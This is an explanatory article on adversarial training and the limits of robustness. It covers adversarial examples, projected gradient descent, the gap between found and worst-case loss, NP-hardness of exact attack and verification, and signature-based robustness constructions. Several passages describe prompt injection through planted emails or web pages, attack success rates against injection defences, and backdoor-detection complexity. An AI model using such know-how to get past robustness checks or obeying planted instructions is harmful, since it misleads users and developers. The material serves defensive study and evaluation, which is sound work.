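# Adversarial training and the attacker's search power: how far robustness extends

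## Adversarial training and the search inside it

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more reliable. A search procedure looks for inputs on which the model fails, training adjusts the model to handle those inputs correctly, and the two steps alternate many times. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s. Developers now also apply it to language models, often to stop hostile text from making a model take actions its user didn't ask for. The resulting protection depends heavily on the search, because training can only use the failures that the search finds.

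### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a label. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to lower the loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong and low when it is right. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) instead held the parameters fixed and adjusted the image to raise the loss. For every network and every image they tried, they found a picture that the network got wrong and that a person could hardly tell from the original, which they called an adversarial example. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a typical one, in which a classifier labels a photograph "tabby cat" with 88% confidence and, after an invisible change, "guacamole" with 99%.

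Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than optimised changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could barely read them, yet a network still classified 51% correctly. Optimised changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The failures occur in small regions around ordinary images, and random sampling rarely lands in one.

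Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a reason. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ pixels by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes visibly. Random shifts mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. They built a one-step attack that computes how the loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

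They also trained a network on the attacked digits. This adversarial training cut its error rate under the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained similar networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise. The improvement therefore came largely from using a search to pick the training inputs.

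### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method into the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. Pairs of inputs and labels come from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ from the set $S$ to the input, and $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the model's loss on the changed input. For each input, the attacker picks the allowed change that gives the highest loss. Training chooses the parameters that make the average of these highest losses as small as possible.

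If the value of this objective is close to zero, the model withstands practically every allowed change on practically every input, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee makes the formulation attractive, but it depends on finding the true inner maximum, which nobody can normally compute for a neural network. In practice, training uses a search instead and updates the parameters as if the most damaging input the search found were the worst one allowed.

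The substitution affects the outer problem too. Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, under which a training step taken at the worst input also lowers the min-max objective. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not hold here, because their networks are not smooth functions and their search finds only approximate maxima. They instead support the procedure with experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

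Their search is projected gradient descent, which improves on the one-step attack by taking many small steps. For one image it goes like this:

1. Start from a random point in the allowed region, for instance an image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how fast the loss would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly.
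3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train on the final image with its correct label.

One round of the search is $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$, where $\Pi_{x+S}$ projects back into the allowed region. For handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a limit of 0.3. For small colour photographs, with values from 0 to 255, they used 7 steps of size 2 and a limit of 8. They restarted the search from many random points and kept reaching similar losses, which they took as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

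Words are discrete and cannot be shifted by a small amount, so a search over text proposes substitutions or whole rephrasings, runs the model on them and keeps whichever scores best. Another kind of search uses a trained attacker, a second model that reinforcement learning has rewarded for writing successful attacks, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Much of this search happens during the attacker's training, before it is given any particular input.

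### Worst-case loss and found loss

The set $S$, called the threat model, contains the inputs, or changes to inputs, that an attacker may use. (In Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the term also covers the attacker's goals and knowledge.) For images, it is usually a limit on how much each pixel may change. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a language model reads during a task. The attacker can typically write anything in that document but cannot alter the user's request. Carlini and colleagues point out that unless the threat model is specified, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an unrestricted attacker could replace the whole picture.

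In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) call an attack exact if it succeeds whenever success is possible within the threat model, and heuristic otherwise. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is exact for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, because the most damaging change can be computed directly from the weights. Against a deep network, both this attack and projected gradient descent are heuristic. Marro and Lombardi also prove that exact attack on a common type of network is NP-hard, which in effect means that no known method is fast in all cases.

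An exact attack succeeds or fails for reasons that lie entirely in the model. With a heuristic attack, failure has two possible explanations: there was nothing to find, or the search missed it. Three quantities keep these apart. The worst-case loss is the highest loss that the model suffers on any input the threat model allows, the inner maximum in the formula above. The found loss is the highest loss that a given search discovers. It can never exceed the worst-case loss, because the search only tries allowed inputs. The search gap is the difference:

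$$\text{search gap} = \text{worst-case loss} - \text{found loss} \;\geq\; 0$$

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define the same gap, averaged over the data, and call it the model's obscurity to an attack. They point out that found loss can only be too low, whereas an estimate of ordinary accuracy may be too high or too low. A larger sample of test images brings the accuracy estimate closer to the truth, but it doesn't correct the error in found loss, because the same search can miss the failures around each image.

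The gap can be very large. Uesato and colleagues re-examined a defence that cleans up each image with a denoising network before classifying it. Its developers had tested it with adversarial images made for the undefended classifier, and it classified 75% of them correctly. Uesato and colleagues attacked the same, unchanged model by running projected gradient descent through the denoiser and the classifier together. With the same limit on how much each pixel could change, accuracy fell to 0%.

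A search can also be weaker because it is shorter. The search budget is how much searching an attacker may do, measured in steps, queries to the model, attempts or floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues was right on 93.2% of images after one run of 40 steps, and on 89.3% when the attacker made 20 runs of 100 steps each. Increasing the budget 50-fold lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points.

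For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker makes the model fail within a stated budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare these rates across different threat models, numbers of attempts or standards of success, and that such comparisons can't show which system is safer. A benchmark can also miscount successes. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, describe one that records a successful prompt injection whenever a certain word appears in the model's answer, so if the word is "cat", an answer containing "indicate" counts. When they checked 1,024 answers by hand, they found 67 that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes.

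The results of Chen and colleagues also show how much the search budget matters. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained a language model on injections built from fixed templates. The attack success rate on that benchmark was 2.9% against six fixed templates and 93.7% against an attacker who could refine an injection over as many as 800 attempts. Chen and colleagues instead trained on the best injection from a search of 240 attempts per example (8 candidates in each of 30 rounds, with a second language model scoring the outcomes). They then reused those injections to train the larger model that these figures describe. Its rates were 1.8% against the templates and 13.3% against the 800-attempt attacker. The stronger training search evidently helped a great deal, but the template results alone would have made the two defences look almost equally good.

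### A model with twenty switches

Suppose a model's input consists of 20 binary features. The threat model allows all $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible inputs, and the model fails on exactly 3 of them.

A tester who tries 10,000 inputs at random finds at least one failure with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{3}{1{,}048{,}576}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8%. In other words, the tester has about a 97% chance of seeing a spotless record from a model that does fail. For an even chance of finding a failure, the tester would need roughly 242,000 random tests. Rarer failures make matters worse: Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a single failure.

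Suppose the loss is 1 on each of the three failing inputs, and two of them have a slope leading up to them: on every other input, the loss is 1 minus 0.05 for each switch that would have to change to reach the nearer of those two. A search can start anywhere, try flipping each of the 20 switches, keep the flip that raises the loss most, and repeat. Each round brings it one switch closer, so it is guaranteed to reach a failure within 20 rounds, or at most 400 trial flips. The random tester had a 2.8% chance of finding one with 25 times as many trials.

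The third failure has no slope, so the loss on neighbouring inputs does not indicate that it is there. A climbing search run from a few dozen random starting points will almost certainly find the other two failures and miss this one. If training then corrects those two, leaving a loss of 0 everywhere except on the third, running the same search again gives a found loss of 0. The worst-case loss is still 1. The search gap was 0 before training, because the search found an input with the highest possible loss, and it is now 1.

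With 20 switches, the remedy is to try every input, which amounts to an exact attack and takes a computer almost no time. But each extra switch doubles the number of inputs to try. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the experiments above, has 784 switches and about $10^{236}$ possible settings.

### The argument

The case against treating adversarial training as proof of reliability extends this reasoning to real models. It has four premises:

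1. Adversarial training corrects only the failures that its inner search finds.
2. No feasible search finds all failures in general.
3. Passing adversarial training therefore bounds only what attackers comparable to the inner search can find. It puts a limit on found loss and leaves worst-case loss open.
4. Later attackers may search harder, with a larger search budget, or differently, with a method that the training did not use.

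The conclusion is that passing adversarial training does not establish worst-case reliability, that is, a low loss on every input the threat model allows.

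## Why finding the worst input is computationally hard

The argument's second premise is that no feasible search finds all failures in general. It comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Theorists have proved the premise for neural networks as a whole class, under a standard but unproven assumption. Their proofs don't show whether it also holds for the networks people train, and experiments have compared search results with exact answers only on small networks.

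### Questions about one input and questions about every input

Theorists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Trying all $2^n$ settings of $n$ switches is not efficient.

The class NP contains questions of the form "is there an x with this property?" for which anyone can check a proposed x in polynomial time. "Is there an allowed change that makes the network misclassify this image?" is one of them. Checking a proposed image only requires running the network and looking at the label, though finding that image may take far longer. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. An efficient method for one NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method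 exists, meaning that P ≠ NP.

Questions of the form "does every x have this property?" make up the class coNP. One counterexample proves that the answer is no, but as far as anyone knows, there is in general no comparably short proof that the answer is yes.

The class $\Sigma_2^P$ (read "sigma-two-P") contains questions of the form "is there an x such that for all y, something holds?" For example, a chess player might ask whether there is a move that works against every possible reply. Even checking a proposed x can be hard, because the condition must hold for every y.

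### Turning a formula into a network

The best-known NP-complete problem is 3SAT. It concerns logical formulas built from clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with OR. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this small example, here with its variables renamed:

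$$(a \lor b \lor c) \land (\lnot a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot b \lor c \lor d)$$

A neural network can compute this formula. The usual building block is the ReLU, a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then:

- NOT $a$ is $1 - a$.
- $a$ OR $b$ is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. If both are 0, this gives $1 - 1 = 0$. If either is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. A third variable is subtracted in the same place.
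- AND is a sum with a threshold. With three clause values $y_1, y_2, y_3$, the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3 - 2)$ is 1 if all three are 1, and 0 otherwise.

For the example formula, the clause values simplify to

$$y_1 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c), \quad y_2 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - 1), \quad y_3 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - c - d).$$

Four of the 16 possible inputs give these results:

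| $a, b, c, d$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can treat the output as a class label. The network gives the original input the label 0, and an attacker wants an allowed input with the label 1. The last row is such an input, and it also satisfies the formula. This formula is easy to satisfy, since 10 of the 16 assignments do so. For a formula with hundreds of variables and clauses, the network is only proportionally larger, but there are far too many assignments to check one by one.

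So far the inputs have been 0 or 1, but a pixel can also take values in between, and the construction fails if fractions are allowed. If every variable is ½, then every negated variable is also ½, each clause adds up to 1½, and every OR outputs 1. The network therefore outputs the label 1 for any formula, including formulas that no assignment satisfies.

Marro and Lombardi solve this by rounding each input before it reaches the logic: values above ½ count as true and the rest as false. A ReLU network cannot jump abruptly from 0 to 1, but computers store inputs with limited precision, so there is a smallest possible difference $\mu$ between two values. The network can climb from 0 to 1 within that difference:

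$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2} - \mu\right)\right]$$

With $\mu = 0.01$, an input of 0.50 gives 0, while 0.51 and 0.80 both give 1. Every input now corresponds to exactly one assignment. As the original input they take the point where all variables equal ½, and an extra check in the network gives that point the label 0. The threat model lets each variable move by up to ½, which covers everything from 0 to 1. An adversarial input then exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. (The OR printed in their appendix wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 0. The version above corrects this, and the theorem stands.)

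This reduction builds on *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which used the same logic gates to study the broader question of whether a network has any input within given linear limits whose output also falls within given linear limits. To handle fractions, *Reluplex* added a small circuit meant to accept only values within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange noticed that it also accepts $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the value 0.2 passes. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof by replacing the circuit with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\frac{1}{2} - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \frac{1}{2}) - \frac{1}{2}$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

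In their proof, the difficulty comes from the number of on-off patterns a network's ReLUs can form. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Once the pattern is fixed, the whole network becomes linear, and standard methods can quickly find an input that meets the constraints or prove that none exists. But the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Practical verifiers succeed by ruling out most patterns without trying each one.

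### What the theorems establish

Because the translation from formula to network is quick, an efficient exact attack would also solve 3SAT efficiently, and with it every problem in NP. Marro and Lombardi prove three results of this kind for ReLU classifiers:

| Question | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker change the label of this input? | Is there an x? | NP-complete |
| Does the label survive every allowed change? | For all x? | coNP-complete |
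| Do permitted parameters exist for which the label survives every allowed change? | Is there a θ such that for all x? | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time search can find an adversarial input in every network that has one. An attacker who finds such an input can prove it exists by showing it, but a developer generally has no short proof that a network has none.

The third result, about the defender, holds even when the network must be robust on only one input. The proof divides a formula's variables into two groups. The first group becomes parameters, which the defender sets to 0 or 1, and the second becomes the input. Robust parameters exist if and only if some setting of the first group makes the formula false for every setting of the second.

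Marro and Lombardi conclude that robust training is strictly harder than attack, and suggest that this is one reason attackers so often break new defences. Their conclusion requires NP ≠ $\Sigma_2^P$, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. P, NP and $\Sigma_2^P$ belong to the lowest levels of the polynomial hierarchy, in which each further level adds another alternation of "is there" and "for all". Most theorists believe that every level contains problems the level below does not. If P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P and the asymmetry would disappear. If P and NP differed but NP equalled $\Sigma_2^P$, exact attack would still be hard, but robust training would be no harder in this sense.

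The asymmetry is weaker evidence about practice than the hardness of attack. It compares exact attack with exact robust training, and real attackers and developers do neither. The theorem also lets the trainer change only certain parameters, to certain values. A trainer free to change every weight could set them all to zero, and the network would be perfectly robust but useless because it would give every input the same label. Practical training is hard because the model must also be accurate, which the theorem doesn't require. The theorem also applies only to defences fixed during training, and Marro and Lombardi reverse the asymmetry with a defence that runs at inference time.

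Deciding whether a model has a backdoor is another problem at the $\Sigma_2^P$ level. The backdoor's trigger is a pattern that makes an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave on every input it is added to. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete when the trigger's values come from a finite set. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, a polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks cannot solve it.

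Even a good estimate of the worst case is hard to compute in general. This follows from a construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, that turns a formula into a network whose highest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. Rounding a fractional input to 0s and 1s never lowers the output, so allowing fractional inputs does not raise the maximum. An earlier theorem shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that are fully satisfiable from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With 600 clauses, the highest output is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second. Estimating the highest output to within 5% would distinguish the two cases, so no polynomial-time method can always do this unless P = NP.

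*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) contains a similar theorem for networks only four units wide that run repeatedly on their own output. With a modest limit on the number of repetitions, approximating the worst-case output to within any fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case, however long it runs.

### Are trained networks hard?

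These theorems all concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to encode a formula, which nobody deploys. NP-hardness rules out a method that is fast on every network, but not one that is fast on every network anyone will ever train. It also describes how effort grows with network size, so it implies nothing about one particular network of fixed size. 3SAT is NP-hard too, but programs that solve it often do well on practical formulas, so practical networks may also be easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues make this comparison, and their verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs in the aircraft networks. Gradient-trained networks might also be easy because gradients guide both training and attacks. Marro and Lombardi accept that they chose their networks without regard to how likely such networks are to arise. They reply that real networks can learn functions as complicated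 as logical formulas, which is plausible but doesn't show that they do.

The problem stays hard when small random noise is added to every weight of the constructed network. Soltanalian analysed this case because training would almost never produce an exact arrangement of weights. Noise does make some other problems easier. For example, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, is slow on specially built examples but fast on slightly perturbed ones. In the 600-clause example, a threshold of 190 separates the two cases with a margin of 10 on either side. Noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 per weight shifts the output by less than 6 on average, even at the input where the shift is largest. The margin and the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the margin still exceeds the average shift for larger formulas. No exact verifier can therefore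 have polynomial expected running time on all such noisy networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

This makes the hardness less fragile than it might seem, but the noisy networks are still close copies of a deliberately constructed one. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that finding the worst input is hard for typical trained networks.

To settle that, one would need an average-case result, about networks drawn from some realistic distribution. Marro and Lombardi point out that such proofs require assumptions about the training data and are very difficult to obtain. Theorists have results for networks with random weights, and these favour the attacker. As *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) recounts, random fully connected ReLU networks have adversarial examples at a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$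 from an input $x$ with $d$ components, leaving aside logarithmic factors. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, that is a change of around 2% of the image's overall size. In some of these networks, provably, an idealised form of gradient descent finds the examples. Finding some failure can thus be easy in a typical random network. But adversarial training aims at models in which the easy failures are gone, and there the open question is whether any remain. (Cryptographic constructions do give average-case hardness, though for networks that someone has deliberately tampered with.)

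### What experiments show about the search gap

Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and five from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different local maxima, points from which no small step raises the loss. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, yet their losses were very similar, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues concluded that finding the worst input is tractable, at least for methods that use gradients.

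The experiment is good evidence that more restarts of the same search would gain little. It is weaker evidence about the worst-case loss, because it compares the search only with itself. If 100,000 random starts all miss a higher peak, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to it. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the share of starting points that lead to a peak can easily be much smaller than that. One failure of the twenty-switch model is an extreme case. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist.

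A better test compares a search's result with the exact answer. Marro and Lombardi did this for 18 combinations of dataset, network design and training method, with about 2,300 test images from each dataset. For each image, they ran seven heuristic attacks, one of which only added random noise, and kept the smallest change that altered the label. An exact solver then calculated the true minimum, called the distance to the decision boundary, which a heuristic can overestimate but not underestimate.

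With settings chosen for strength, the pooled attacks overestimated the true distance by an average of 4.09% for digits and 2.21% for photographs. With faster settings, the figures were 4.65% and 2.04%. The faster attacks took about eight hours on one machine with a consumer graphics card, while the main experiment, including the exact solver, used about 45,000 processor-core hours. A simple linear formula also predicted the true distance well from the attacks' estimates. The search gap on these networks was evidently small for most images, which is the strongest evidence against reading the hardness theorems as a description of practice.

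Even a small overestimate matters near the limit of a threat model. If the true distance is 0.100 and the attacks find 0.104, a tester who allows changes up to 0.102 will wrongly judge the image safe. More importantly, Marro and Lombardi left out the images for which the exact solver failed to establish the optimum, on average 11.95% of the digits and 16.30% of the photographs. We don't know whether the attacks did equally well on those. The networks were also tiny, with between roughly 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, because the solver could not have handled larger ones. With ordinary training, they classified only 48% to 56% of the photographs correctly.

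Exact verification has improved since then, but the networks it can handle are still far smaller than modern language models, which have billions of parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the current test problems. One is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks change only one pixel. The two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, have just two and three layers. Another set of problems comes from six image networks trained to make robustness provable. When the set's developers gave a leading verifier 1,000 seconds per image, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, about 5%, and on 14.33% of images for the worst network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) also describes networks of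 more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

The competition also uses the reduction from 3SAT to check the verifiers. Its organisers take 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables each, and encode them as ReLU networks. Since the organisers know the right answers, they can spot wrong verdicts, which reveal bugs in the verifiers.

Trained networks, like hand-built ones, can have failures that strong searches miss. *SoundnessBench* (2024), another test for verifiers, includes networks trained to have known failures that projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, do not find. Because these failures are deliberate, the benchmark doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces them. It does show that a network can withstand standard attacks and still have a large search gap.

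For large models, the premise holds in practice whether or not they resemble the networks in the proofs. Developers have no search that is known to find every failure, and no exact answer they can use to measure what their search missed. The small gaps that Marro and Lombardi measured may or may not persist in models a thousand or a million times larger. Their experiments also used only images, so they offer little guidance about attacks on text.

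Attackers have no efficient exact search either, but an attacker needs only one failure and can spend a long time on a single model. During training, the inner search has to run again for every example as the parameters change, which leaves little time for each run.

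## Robustness against attackers of bounded strength

Real attackers cannot search every allowed input either, so a model that fails on some inputs may still be safe in practice, as long as nobody finds them. The argument's third premise, which depends on this possibility, is that passing adversarial training bounds what attackers comparable to the inner search can find. How much protection this gives depends on what "comparable" means.

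### Naming the attackers

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define robustness through a game between a challenger and an attacker:

1. The challenger trains a model on randomly drawn examples.
2. The challenger draws a fresh example and gives it to the attacker, along with its correct label.
3. The attacker may query the model and draw more examples, and then returns a changed version of the input.

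The attacker wins if the change stays within a set limit and the model gives the wrong label. The model may also answer with a special symbol that means "someone has tampered with this", in which case the attacker loses. For a class $\mathcal{A}$ of attackers, the risk is the highest chance of winning that any of them has:

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{\mathcal{A}} = \sup_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr[A \text{ wins}]$$

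Search-relative robustness is low loss against every attacker in a stated class, so a claim of it means little without the class. If the class contains only an attacker who changes nothing, the risk is the ordinary error rate. If it contains every attacker who respects the perturbation limit, however much computing they need, the risk is the error rate on worst-case inputs. An intermediate class might contain all attackers that a circuit of at most $s$ gates can carry out. Adding attackers to a class never lowers the risk.

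Garg and colleagues took the game from cryptography, where security usually has this form too. No scheme that uses a short key can hide a much longer message from an attacker with unlimited computing power, so cryptographers show only that every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible chance of success, meaning a chance that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key length. To prove this, they normally have to assume that some mathematical problem is hard.

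Adversarial training offers a narrower kind of security than cryptography does. The cryptographer's class of attackers contains every polynomial-time method, including those nobody has invented yet. Adversarial training tests a model against one search method or a handful, and nothing in the procedure extends the result to other methods that run equally fast.

### From one attacker to another

A simple guarantee does connect the training search to other attackers. Write $F_A(\theta)$ for the average loss that attacker $A$ finds on fresh inputs to a model with parameters $\theta$. Let $T$ be the training search, $B$ some other attacker and $\theta^*$ the final model. Suppose that

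- $F_T(\theta^*) \leq e$, so the training search finds little on the final model, and
- $F_B(\theta^*) - F_T(\theta^*) \leq d$, so the other attacker beats the training search by at most $d$ on that model.

Then

$$F_B(\theta^*) = F_T(\theta^*) + \left[F_B(\theta^*) - F_T(\theta^*)\right] \leq e + d.$$

If the second condition holds with the same $d$ for every attacker in a class, the model has search-relative robustness against that class, with a loss of at most $e + d$. If the class includes an exact attack, the smallest $d$ that works is the average search gap.

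The proof is trivial, so the argument depends on the two conditions. For the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, $d$ was about four percentage points when the second attacker ran the same search for longer. For the denoising defence that Uesato and colleagues broke, $d$ was 75 points. In both cases, researchers found $d$ by running the second attacker.

A developer can measure $e$ by running the training search on fresh inputs. If the search fails on all of 1,000 such inputs, the developer can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than about 3 in 1,000. The inputs have to be fresh because a model may resist attack on its training examples but not on others. The training log can't replace this test because it records losses on training inputs, for parameters that have since changed.

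The second condition is harder to check, and it must hold on the final model. In the twenty-switch example, no attacker could beat the climbing search before training, but after training, an attacker who happened to know the isolated failure would beat it by the largest possible margin. So comparing two attackers on an earlier version of a model doesn't establish how they compare on the released version.

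The average $d$ can also hide failures on individual inputs. An average of 0.01 might mean that the second attacker does slightly better on every input, or that it succeeds completely on one input in a hundred where the training search finds nothing. An attacker who can choose which inputs to attack will choose those inputs, so against such an attacker the two conditions have to hold for each input.

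### Attackers that find different failures

Equal computing power does not keep $d$ small. In the original twenty-switch model, suppose that the isolated failure has 17 switches on and 3 off, while the two failures with slopes have 10 on and 10 off. One attacker runs the climbing search from 15 random starting points, using up to 6,000 trials. The other tries all $1 + 20 + 190 + 1{,}140 + 4{,}845 = 6{,}196$ inputs with at most 4 switches off.

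| Attacker | Trials | Two failures with slopes | Isolated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing search | up to 6,000 | almost certainly finds both | almost certainly misses it |
| Systematic search | 6,196 | misses both | finds it |

If the developer trains against only the climbing search or only the systematic search, the other still succeeds, so neither attacker is stronger than the other. A longer run of a search is at least as strong as the shorter run it contains, but it may be impossible to rank two different methods. The developer can cover both attackers by running both searches and keeping the worse result, which takes about 12,000 trials. The combined search would still miss an isolated failure with 10 switches off.

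Based on their restart experiments, Mądry and colleagues suggested that a network robust to their search would be robust to every attack that relies only on gradients. They called such attacks "in some sense, universal" for the practice of the time. Their claim concerned small changes to pixels.

The ranking of attackers changes for rotations and shifts of an image. The attacker chooses only an angle and two distances, so a grid search can try a regular set of combinations. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), gradient search did much worse than the grid, and also worse than keeping the most damaging of ten random tries. The loss had many low local maxima, and for handwritten digits it also had large flat regions with no slope to follow. A grid search is impractical for pixel changes because there are far too many combinations.

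### A model protected by signatures

A model's failures can be too hard for any practical attacker to find, and this protects the model. Garg and colleagues proved that this can happen. They start with any classifier that small changes can fool and use digital signatures to build a related task around it. In a signature scheme, a secret key turns a message into a short signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Without the secret key, no efficient method can produce a valid signature for a new message.

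Every input in the new task has three parts: the original picture, a signature on that picture, and the public key. Each picture has its own pair of keys. The public key is written in an error-correcting code, so a reader can recover it even if a fixed share of its bits are wrong. The new classifier recovers the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the old classifier labels the picture; otherwise, the new one reports tampering.

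An attacker who wants a wrong label has four options:

- Changing only the signature leaves the picture as it was, so the old classifier gives the same answer as before.
- Changing the picture and keeping the old signature makes the check fail.
- Changing the picture and forging a signature for it is infeasible for a bounded attacker.
- Swapping in a new public key, for which the attacker holds the secret key, would take more changes than the limit permits, because the code corrects smaller ones.

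An attacker with unlimited computing power can take a picture that fools the old classifier and try every possible signature until one passes. This could take around $10^{77}$ attempts with a 256-bit signature, but because the signature is short, the result differs from the original in only a few places. Such an attacker therefore does at least as well as against the old classifier, provided it may also change the signature. A bounded attacker cannot make that many attempts, so its success rate exceeds the old classifier's error rate without any attack by at most a negligible amount.

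Garg and colleagues have a second construction for systems that must give a label even when an input looks suspicious. Each input contains many copies of a signature, and its label is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is invalid. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. A bounded attacker can't spoil every copy of a valid signature or forge a new one. An unbounded attacker can replace one invalid copy with a valid one, so the classifier answers 1 for every input labeled 0 and is wrong half the time.

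These constructions settle a question of principle, which is how Garg and colleagues present them, but they leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have the same property. In the first construction, the old classifier is still just as fragile, and the signature only stops a bounded attacker from exploiting its failures. The protection also requires a limit on how much of the input an attacker can change. An attacker who can replace the whole input, for example by planting a document for a language model to read, can generate a new pair of keys and sign anything. Accepting only a single trusted key would prevent this, but safety would then depend on what the key's owner agreed to sign.

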